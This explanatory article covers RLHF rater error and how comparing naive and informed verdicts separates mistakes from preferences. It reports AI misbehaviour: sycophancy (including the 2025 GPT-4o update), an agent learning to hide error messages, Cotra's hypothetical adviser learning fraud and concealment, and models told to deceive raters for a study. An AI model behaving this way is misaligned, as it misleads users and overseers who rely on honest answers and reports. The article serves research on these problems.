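# Comparing Naive and Informed Rater Judgments to Separate Preferences from Mistakes

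## How rater verdicts train a model, and why mistakes matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Raters, also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, compare a model's answers and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they marked. The method became widely known with the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT and remains a standard part of chatbot training.

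Raters sometimes favour answers the developer hoped they would reject, such as ones that flatter the user, sound too confident or contain a hidden error. The rater may like such answers, or may have missed what was wrong with them. Researchers can find out which by comparing naive and informed judgments. They record a rater's unaided verdict, provide the truth, more time or some other help, and see whether the verdict changes.

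### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF exists because some goals are hard to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of judging which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. A reader can usually choose between them, but no one has a formula for the choice, whereas a programmer can write a check for whether a sum is right. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also much easier than writing a good one.

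The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. First, raters read a prompt with two or more answers and indicate which they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this scale to a win or loss before training. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the others shown, so all of the answers, including the winner, may be wrong.

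The second step replaces the raters with a model of them. A chatbot in training produces far more answers than people could read, so the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual way to fit these numbers to the verdicts is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the predicted split among raters depends only on the difference between them. Equal rewards give an even split. If r(A) is higher by 1, about 73% of raters are predicted to choose A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded verdicts as well as possible. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so a verdict based on a false belief moves the reward as much as one based on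 taste.

In the third step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model, because answers get worse when training pushes too hard on the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula for the ideal result of this trade-off. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

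That multiplication can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the chatbot. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, and the starting model writes the two equally often. The reward gap that fits a 60–40 split is about 0.41. With β set to 5, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 7.6, so the chatbot flatters 88% of the time. This arithmetic assumes a reward model that fits the raters perfectly and training that reaches its exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neither holds in practice, but the direction of the effect does not depend on these numbers.

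Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. When a program can check an answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, they can reward correctness directly, without raters. Rater mistakes still matter for tasks no program can grade, such as giving advice, explanations or feedback on a user's work. AI models also make some of the comparisons that people used to make, although Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI verdicts used to train the latest models is unknown. Switching to AI judges does not by itself remove the problem, because human and AI judges share several biases, according to the review of earlier work in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026).

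### What developers want, what raters say, what the reward model predicts

The word "reward" can cover three different things, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, pull apart:

- R* is what the developer truly wants from an answer, for example that a program be correct. Establishing it typically takes experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for training at scale.
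- R-human is the verdict of an individual rater, usually under time pressure.
- R-train is the score that stands in for R-human during training, typically the output of a reward model. It is the only one of the three that training pushes up directly.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The chatbot returns a few tidy lines of code, with a clear explanation, that sort the list and return the middle element. The rater tries the function on 3, 1 and 2, gets the correct answer of 2, and approves. But when a list has an even number of elements, the median is the average of the middle two. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. The program is wrong, so R* is low, but R-human is high because the rater approved it. If many verdicts are like this one, R-train will also be high, because the reward model will have learned to favor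 tidy code with a clear explanation, and nothing in its data identifies the error.

A full set of tests would have caught the error. The result of those tests is an example of ground truth, which is the answer established by a method more reliable than the rater. For a question about a long story, ground truth might be the choice that several careful readers agree on with no time limit. These readers can also be wrong, but the comparison only requires them to be wrong less often than the rater. The goldfish poems have no ground truth.

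The difference between R-train and R-human is a fault in the reward model, and people can often spot its effects. A chatbot that exploits a quirk in the reward model may produce answers that look bad to readers, who can then reject them. The difference between R-human and R* is harder to deal with, because an answer that exploits it looks good to the people whose job is to check it. Better reward modelling would not fix this, since a perfect copy of the raters would reproduce their errors.

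Adding more raters does not solve this either. Random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that many raters share do not. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that rater mistakes can be correlated. If most raters test the median function only on short lists of odd length, a larger pool of raters reinforces the same mistake in the reward model.

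### Flattering, confident and subtly wrong answers

Three kinds of answer come up again and again in research on rater error.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to praise work that does not deserve it or agree with users who are mistaken, though researchers define the term in slightly different ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use it for any case where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira and colleagues use it more narrowly, for affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, and counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer when the question is put neutrally. For example, a chatbot that agrees that Sydney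 is the capital of Australia is sycophantic if it would have answered "Canberra" to a user who expressed no opinion, but not if it would have answered "Sydney" to everyone. The definitions all involve agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or useful criticism.

The confident answer may be right, but it states its claims with more certainty than the evidence supports. Raters can take a sure tone as a sign of knowledge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* lists assertiveness, along with length and agreement with the user, among the features that raters favour without being asked to judge them.

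The subtly wrong answer contains an error that takes time or skill to find, like the median function.

An answer can be subtly wrong, confident and flattering all at once, but raters are more likely to have a real preference for some of these traits than for others. Hardly anyone wants a program that fails, so a verdict for the subtly wrong answer is almost certainly a mistake. A verdict for the confident answer is less clear, because a reader in a hurry might reasonably choose a plain statement over a page of qualifications and accept the risk. Flattery is the hardest to judge, because plenty of people enjoy a compliment they know to be generous.

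### Cotra's conjecture

Sharma and colleagues trace the worry about approval to Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references to check and no trusted adult to ask. Some candidates are "Saints", who want to help, some are "Schemers", who have their own plans, and some are "Sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The child can ask each candidate to explain a strategy but can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good, and so may well hire a Sycophant.

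The child stands for the people who train a powerful AI model, and the hiring process stands for training. Cotra conjectures that training on human approval can produce a model that pursues approval itself, and that fallible evaluators will sometimes reward bad behaviour because it looks good. In one of the essay's examples, a financial adviser model that earns approval by making money for its customers may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. Evaluators who discover the fraud can withdraw their approval, but Cotra sees no guarantee that this will teach the model honesty rather than better concealment.

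Cotra also gives the optimists' reply that if people reward honest answers wherever they can check them, the model may also be honest where they cannot, because answering every question honestly is the easiest habit for training to find. No study of raters can settle which side is right about powerful future models. But experiments can test a smaller part of the conjecture, that raters approve things they would reject if they saw them clearly. Wen and colleagues later tested whether training on feedback makes this problem worse.

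The analogy also combines two different failures. A child who hires a candidate because of an impressive but hopeless business plan has made a mistake, and explaining the plan would help. A child who hires a candidate for promising no more dentist appointments already understands the offer, so explaining the business plan would make no difference.

### Why it matters which one it is

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert recounts that the chatbot congratulated a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the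 problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals the company trains on. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user took the praise for an honest assessment or saw through it and enjoyed it anyway.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why a rater might reward agreement with a false claim, one a preference and the other a mistake. The rater may know that the claim is false but favour the answer that is kinder or saves the user's face. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and think the answer that agrees is correct. Telling the second rater the truth should change the verdict, whereas the first rater already knew it. Casper and colleagues also list raters who pursue the wrong goals separately from raters who make mistakes or are misled, and they include sycophancy in both categories.

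If raters are mistaken, they want the same thing as the developer but need help to recognise it. Practical remedies include more time, access to sources, expert raters, or a written critique that points out the flaw. For shared misconceptions, another remedy is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. Lambert mentions this as an open question in data collection, and an awkward one, because a long conversation cannot easily pause while a second person compares the replies.

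If raters like flattery and know what it is, none of this will help. Careful, well-informed raters would still choose the flattering answer, and collecting more of their verdicts would make the reward model match that preference more accurately. The dispute is then over R* itself. A developer could overrule the raters, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, as Shapira and colleagues propose. That may be the right decision, but the developer could not justify it as giving raters what they want.

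Telling a mistake from a preference requires two judgments of the same answers. A rater gives a naive verdict without help, under ordinary working conditions. An informed verdict comes from a rater who has received the truth, more time, sources, expert help or a critique. If raters abandon the flattering answer once they are informed, this suggests a mistake, while continuing to choose it suggests a preference.

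A third possibility is that some verdicts express no settled preference at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and may answer differently when asked again months later. A rater with no settled preference might switch to the honest answer after reading a correction, but might equally have switched without one, which makes any change harder to interpret.

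## Designing the comparison and counting reversals

To separate the reversals a correction causes from those that would have happened anyway, a researcher needs a simple model of what goes into a verdict and a control group that judges twice without learning anything new.

### Values and beliefs in a verdict

A verdict depends on what the rater values and on what the rater believes about the answers:

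P(choose A) = σ(β(E[u(A)] − E[u(B)]))

Here u(A) is how much the rater would value answer A if they knew everything relevant about it, such as whether it is true. E[u(A)] is the average of u(A) over the possibilities the rater has in mind, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference between the two answers' averages into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. β measures how reliably the rater picks the answer that seems better, and when it is 0 the rater picks each answer with equal probability. This β is unrelated to the β for training pressure in the previous section.

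Suppose answer A is flattering and wrong, answer B is plain and right, and two raters, Maya and Tom, both think there is an 80% chance that A is right. Maya gives 3 points for being right and 1 for a flattering tone. Tom gives 1 point for being right and 2.2 for the tone. To Maya, A seems worth 0.8 × 3 + 1 = 3.4 points and B seems worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. To Tom, A seems worth 3 points and B 0.2. The gap is 2.8 for each rater, so with β set to 1, both naive raters choose A 94% of the time. Once they learn that A is wrong, Maya's chance of choosing it falls to 12%, while Tom still chooses it 77% of the time.

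*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula of this kind to study raters who see only part of what an AI model did. In one example, an AI agent that can suppress error messages has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. If the log contains nothing about the second piece, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater with ordinary values will prefer this clean log to one with an error in it if they mistakenly believe that hiding is unlikely, and training on such judgments teaches the agent to hide errors.

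Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as how much better an outcome looks to the rater than it is, and the underestimation error as how much worse it looks. If answers are simply right or wrong, worth 1 or 0, and the rater is sure of the verdict, the overestimation error is 1 for every wrong answer the rater accepts. Its average over all wrong answers is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Underestimation also causes problems, because an agent with a suspicious rater may learn to fill the log with proof of success that the rater would rather not read.

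Many raters see the whole answer but misjudge it because they lack the skill to tell, for example, whether a proof is correct. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the model to this case. It describes an answer by its features, such as correctness, and separates how far each feature is present from how far the rater believes it is.

A researcher who knew a rater's beliefs exactly could try to correct the verdicts by calculation, without informing the rater. Lang and Forré give the example of raters who watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could count their approval in favour of grasping. But Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited verdicts and perfect knowledge of the beliefs are sometimes not enough to determine the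 rater's values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the researcher can infer only an average value for the two outcomes from the verdicts, and not how much the rater would mind the suppression. A rater who is told which outcome happened can value each one separately.

### The assumption that information changes only beliefs

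The explanation of Maya's reversal assumes that the correction changed her beliefs but not u, and that she made both choices by the same rule, with the same β. Her verdicts cannot prove either assumption.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this difficulty is. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and error. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, the behaviour of someone who seems to pursue money competently also fits a person who wants poverty and gets every decision wrong.

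Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring what people want from what they do. Two of the simplest accounts of a person are that they want exactly what they do and never err, and that they want nothing and act the same way regardless. Reversing both a person's wants and how they act on them leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. To choose between such accounts, a researcher needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, which observation alone cannot supply. A sceptic could hold that Maya valued flattery all along and that the correction muddled her judgment. The reason to reject this is the widely shared assumption that a true and relevant fact usually improves a judgment.

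Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice, who holds strong cards, calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. In a footnote, they add that in practice one could tell which explanation is right by watching Alice when she knew Bob's hand, but only because people already assume a great deal when they interpret one another. Watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand is equivalent to collecting an informed verdict.

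Economists rely on a similar assumption when they give people facts and watch their choices change. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, note that in standard theories, choices depend on preferences, constraints and beliefs, and information affects choices by changing beliefs and perceived constraints. A rater's constraints include the time limit and the rating instructions. If informed raters also get longer to think, a researcher can't tell whether the truth or the extra time changed their minds.

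The assumption can fail because a correction also draws attention to accuracy, so a rater who knew all along that the flattering answer was wrong may start to give that error more weight. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, recommend recording beliefs beforehand to help separate attention from a change of belief. A correction that works by informing people should mostly move raters who had the facts wrong, so if raters who already had them right switch just as often, it is affecting them in some other way. They also suggest an active control group, which receives different information instead of none. For raters, this could be a true statement on the same topic that favours neither answer.

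### Collecting the two verdicts

A researcher can ask the same raters before and after informing them, or compare an uninformed group with a separate informed one. Asking the same raters shows which verdicts changed, while separate groups show only the net change, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. But raters asked twice may stick to their first answer to stay consistent, which would make some mistakes look like preferences.

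Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this worry in six studies in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*. Measuring the same people repeatedly made the estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. That favours asking the same raters twice. However, the evidence comes from surveys, and a rater who has just endorsed a false answer may feel more need to defend it than a survey respondent would. A simple safeguard is to add a group that reads the correction before giving any verdict. If this group chooses the wrong answer less often than informed raters who had already judged once, some of the raters who judged twice were probably defending their first choice.

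A forced choice makes a reversal easy to define, but it doesn't distinguish a near-tie from a firm preference. A rating scale does, but the researcher must then decide how large a change counts as a reversal. Ghafouri and colleagues used a threshold of 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single rater's scores. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the same reply to the word "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

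The researcher has to collect both verdicts in the same form. Ghafouri and colleagues point to older research on decision making in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher score. A study that collected naive choices and informed ratings could therefore find reversals that the information did not cause.

Raters should not see their earlier verdict when they judge again, and the answers should appear in a new random order, so that a habit of picking the answer on the left isn't mistaken for a stable opinion. The correction should state the fact and let the rater work out which answer it favours, for example "The capital of Australia is Canberra" rather than "Answer A is wrong". Whoever writes the corrections should not know how the raters voted. These precautions make raters less likely to do what they think the researcher wants, but don't rule it out.

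### How often verdicts change anyway

Even a rater with fixed values and beliefs will sometimes switch. If someone independently has a 70% chance of choosing A each time, 30% of their first verdicts for A will be followed by verdicts for B, without any new information. Raters with no settled preference will switch more often. A re-asking control measures how often this happens by having a group judge the same answers twice and telling them nothing in between.

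In a close precedent from economics, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of their own choices and let them revise. Some pairs were inconsistent by a standard rule of rational choice. Roughly half were consistent and served as a placebo, which also made it less obvious to students that being asked to look again meant they had chosen wrongly. Among the students who attended both sessions, 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs led to a revision, against 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so the invitation to reconsider had very little effect by itself.

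The 1.9% rate comes from students who could see their earlier choices, so it shouldn't be taken as the normal rate for raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten raters judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). In some of the other 24, they may have switched to a tie rather than to the opposite answer. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first rated it "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better".

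The two studies differ in too many ways to read much into the exact gap, but it does show why a researcher cannot borrow a baseline from elsewhere. The control group has to match the informed group in its delay, its instructions and what raters can see of their earlier verdicts. It should also judge the same pairs of answers, because verdicts on some pairs are much less stable than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found this pattern in AI judges. Two of them changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again, but their verdicts never changed on many questions and were close to random on others.

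### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher randomly assigns 400 raters to two arms of 200 and shows each rater one pair of answers, one flattering but wrong and the other plain but right. In each arm, 80 naive verdicts favour the flattering answer. The informed arm then learns the truth and judges again, while the re-asking control judges again with no new information.

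| | Informed arm | Re-asking control |
|---|---|---|
| Naive verdicts for the wrong answer | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, switched to the right answer | 50 | 14 |
| Naive verdicts for the right answer | 120 | 120 |
| Of these, switched to the wrong answer | 6 | 12 |
| Final verdicts for the wrong answer | 36 | 78 |

The reversals that matter most here are those from the wrong answer to the right one. Their rate is 50/80 = 62.5% in the informed arm and 14/80 = 17.5% in the control. The excess reversal rate is the difference between them:

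62.5% − 17.5% = 45%

By this calculation, 36 of the 80 naive verdicts for the wrong answer changed because of the information. Another 14 were unstable and would probably have changed anyway. The remaining 30 are persistent verdicts, which did not change after the correction.

These are estimates for the group, and they don't identify the 36 raters concerned. With samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval for the excess rate is about 31.5% to 58.5%, or 25 to 47 verdicts. The figure of 36 may also understate how many verdicts rested on missing information, since a verdict can be both unstable and mistaken. The correction changed 36 (55%) of the 66 verdicts that would otherwise have stayed the same. If the same share of the 14 unstable verdicts also rested on a false belief, that adds about 8, for a total of 44.

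Switches from right to wrong should be counted separately. In the control arm, 12 of the 120 correct verdicts (10%) became wrong, compared with 6 (5%) in the informed arm. The information therefore seems to have kept about 6 raters from abandoning the right answer, in addition to the 36 it led to correct a wrong one. Together, these account for the difference of 42 in final wrong verdicts, with 78 in the control arm and 36 in the informed arm. Combining all switches would give rates of 28% in the informed arm and 13% in the control, but would hide the fact that the information increased switches to the right answer and reduced switches away from it. It's best to decide which direction is the main measure before seeing the data.

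With separate groups of raters, the researcher would have known only that 80 of 200 chose the wrong answer without being told the truth and 36 of 200 chose it after being told. If the same people had produced both totals, anywhere from 0 to 36 of them could have chosen the wrong answer both times. The researcher would therefore have known almost nothing about the number of persistent verdicts, the main quantity of interest in the study.

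McNemar's test checks whether the switches within one arm lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the verdicts that stayed the same and compares the two kinds of switch, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For the informed arm, this statistic is (50 − 6)²/56 = 34.6. If switches were equally likely in both directions, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 34.6 less than once in a hundred million times. For the control arm, it is (14 − 12)²/26 = 0.15, which could easily occur by chance.

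The statistic can be low in the control even when many verdicts changed. If 50 raters had switched each way, it would be zero even though half of all verdicts had changed. The claim is about the difference between the arms, so it isn't enough for one arm to pass the test and the other to fail. That difference is the excess reversal rate, and its confidence interval excludes zero by a wide margin. These calculations also treat the verdicts as independent. When ten raters supply 75 verdicts, one erratic rater can shift the result, so the analysis has to group the verdicts by rater.

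### What the persistent verdicts might be

A few of the 30 persistent verdicts may be slips rather than preferences, even though these raters chose the flattering answer after hearing the truth. Maya, who cares far more about truth than flattery, still picks the flattering answer 12% of the time when she knows it is wrong. If all 80 raters were like her, nine or ten would still choose the flattering answer by chance after the correction.

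Other raters may not believe the correction, in which case their second verdict is no better informed than their first. Researchers can check by asking them afterwards which answer they think is true. Haaland and colleagues note that asking people for their beliefs again after giving them a fact mainly measures whether they trusted it or paid attention. If 12 of the 30 still think the flattering answer is correct, they are making the same mistake as before, and a more credible source might change their minds.

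Raters may also be defending their earlier choice. The group that reads the correction first helps check this. In the informed arm, 36 of 200 final verdicts (18%) were for the wrong answer. If only 10% of raters in the correction-first group chose it, attachment to a first verdict could explain about 16 of those 36.

The remaining raters, like Tom, accept that the answer is wrong but care more about its tone. This is a preference of some kind, but not necessarily one for wrong answers. By Tom's own scoring, an answer that was both flattering and right would be worth 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the flattering wrong one. He chose the wrong answer because the right one was plain. A researcher can test for this by rewriting the right answer in a warmer tone and asking again. The test works for a question about the capital of Australia, but less well for feedback on a bad poem, where the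 praise the rater wants is itself false and an accurate answer can't include it.

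## Choosing the answers and taking the unaided verdict

Counting reversals works only if the researcher knows which answer is wrong and the two answers differ in little else. Ordinary chatbot conversations rarely supply such pairs, so researchers usually have to build them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations that found only 12 answers with factual claims, because most people had asked for recommendations, emotional support or opinions. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, but two cases are too few to show what attracts users to wrong answers.

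### Building a pair with a known flaw

*Style Over Substance* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a correct answer to each question and several faulty ones, each with a chosen kind of error. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts and bad suggestions. GPT-4 also wrote versions of about 100 and 50 words, so that length could vary separately from accuracy. The researchers left out role-play and creative writing, where quality is largely a matter of taste. They checked every answer by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested error. They also had raters judge each pair in both orders.

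Studying flattery takes more versions. Suppose a user writes, "I think the Sun is yellow when viewed from space." It actually looks white. Four possible replies combine truth and praise:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | From space, the Sun looks white. | From space, the Sun looks yellow. |
| With praise | You have a real eye for astronomy. From space, the Sun looks white. | You have a real eye for astronomy. From space, the Sun looks yellow. |

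The two answers in each row differ only in whether they are right, and the two in each column differ only in whether they include praise. A researcher who compares only the right answer without praise and the wrong answer with praise can't tell whether correctness or praise decided the verdict.

A preference for agreement is harder to separate from error than a preference for praise, because only a wrong answer can agree with a mistaken user. One solution is to keep the answers the same and change the user's message. Some raters see the two plain answers under "I think the Sun is yellow when viewed from space", and others see them under "What colour is the Sun when viewed from space?" If both groups choose the wrong answer equally often, the raters who choose it probably believe it. If the first group chooses it more often, either raters like agreement with the user for its own sake, or the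 user's opinion made the false claim seem more likely to them.

Researchers now often have an AI model write the different versions, which can introduce unintended differences. A model asked to make an answer friendlier may also make it longer or more certain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first rewrites an answer to agree more with the user, then rewrites the result to remove the agreeable language. Raters compare the two rewrites and never see the original, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should appear in both.

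Even so, someone should check that the versions differ as intended. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, has a method for checking confidence. People saw two texts that made the same claim, in random left-right order, and marked on a five-point scale which one made it more confidently. The raters whose verdicts will count should not do this check, because they would learn what to look for.

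Researchers should collect the naive verdict by asking the usual question of which answer is better, because asking which is correct would draw raters' attention to accuracy. If researchers also want to know what raters believe, they can ask after the verdict. They should also hide where each answer came from, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) finds that source labels bias people's judgments of fallacious arguments.

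### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The best-known test of how raters judge flattering answers is in a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, who collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health and diet myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked those with a web search and GPT-4's help.

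The researchers estimated how hard each misconception was to recognise by asking the chatbot Claude 2 whether the claim was true. The more probability Claude 2 gave to "true", the harder they rated the claim. They then divided the claims into eight levels of difficulty, with "sound can travel through a vacuum" on the easiest and "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational" on the hardest. The levels are not evenly spaced. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so roughly the first six levels contain claims it rated almost certainly false.

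For every misconception, a user states the claim and asks for a comment. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, without the usual training in honesty, wrote two replies. One refuted the claim in a paragraph. For the other, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly and argue persuasively that the claim was true. In the example about the Sun, this reply attributes the white Sun in NASA's photographs to special camera filters.

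The model produced 4,096 versions of each sycophantic reply, and a reward model picked the best. Raters compared that reply with a truthful correction that had not gone through this selection. Because Sharma and colleagues wanted to imitate a highly capable but sycophantic model, the results are better evidence of how well raters resist skilled deception than of how they respond to the typical flattery of a 2023 chatbot.

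Five raters judged each pair, giving 1,330 verdicts in total. They saw the user's message and the two replies, chose the better reply, and were told not to check facts elsewhere. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. The first version of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that, on the hardest level, the average rater chose the sycophantic reply in over 35% of cases.

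Taking a majority vote among the five raters improved the results. If each rater independently had a 35% chance of choosing the sycophantic reply for any given claim, the majority would choose it about 24% of the time. But a vote helps less when raters share the same misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may be hard to eliminate using only feedback from non-experts.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human verdicts. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above the truthful one 45% of the time. In a further test, it picked the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, though some of the replies were truthful. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply it picked was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picks a truthful reply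 if there is one.

The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic replies did not agree with anything the raters had said. Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether independent raters can tell convincing arguments for the truth from convincing arguments for falsehoods. Choosing the sycophantic reply is therefore more likely to be a mistake than a sign that the rater enjoys being agreed with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines the separate question of how people rate assistants that agree with them.

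Still, some of these verdicts may not have been mistakes. Raters were asked which reply was better, and one who knew the claim was false could still have preferred the false reply for its style or its kindness to the user. Raters didn't report which reply they believed, and they were never told the truth and asked to judge again. The user also stated the misconception every time, so the study can't show whether raters would have found the same false paragraph as convincing in reply to a neutral question.

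### Agreeing with an opinion

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether raters prefer agreeable answers when the question has no factual answer. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and used the double rewrite to produce a more agreeable and a more neutral answer to each. Three raters judged every pair, with ties allowed, and chose the agreeable version about half the time. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75–85% of the time.

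An even split could mean that raters don't care about agreement, or that some like it and others dislike it. How often raters chose the same version doesn't settle this. Bharadwaj and colleagues set aside 15 pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, then scored each remaining pair as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a vote of two to one. The average was 74.1%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, since they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. Raters with no settled preference and raters with strong but opposite tastes could both produce the observed figure, and a re-asking control would help to tell them apart.

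Developers who replaced the raters with these AI judges in training would have increased the reward for agreement, even though the raters as a group showed no clear preference for it. But the questions have no ground truth, so the study couldn't measure how often either group would accept a false answer because it was agreeable. The raters were also judging agreement with someone else's opinion, as raters did in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

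Votes by real users fill part of that gap. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human verdicts, using an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, whose raters judged as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which contains verdicts from five countries, collected to study diverse values.

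Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. For accurate factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's users may have been more willing to reward unwarranted agreement because the claims were their own. The comparison can't establish that, since the collections also differ in their questions, instructions and raters. Nor did anyone match the answers in each pair, and the two in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and can differ in many ways. Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding that matching the user's views helps to predict verdicts in HH-RLHF has the same weakness.

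### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used instructions to vary how confident answers sounded. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for some answers and to be cautious and uncertain for others. They also asked for simple or complex language. They collected 1,500 answers, and the raters never saw the instructions.

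Three separate groups of raters judged these answers. One scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether it contained various kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although simpler answers tended to seem less assertive. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the answers really contained.

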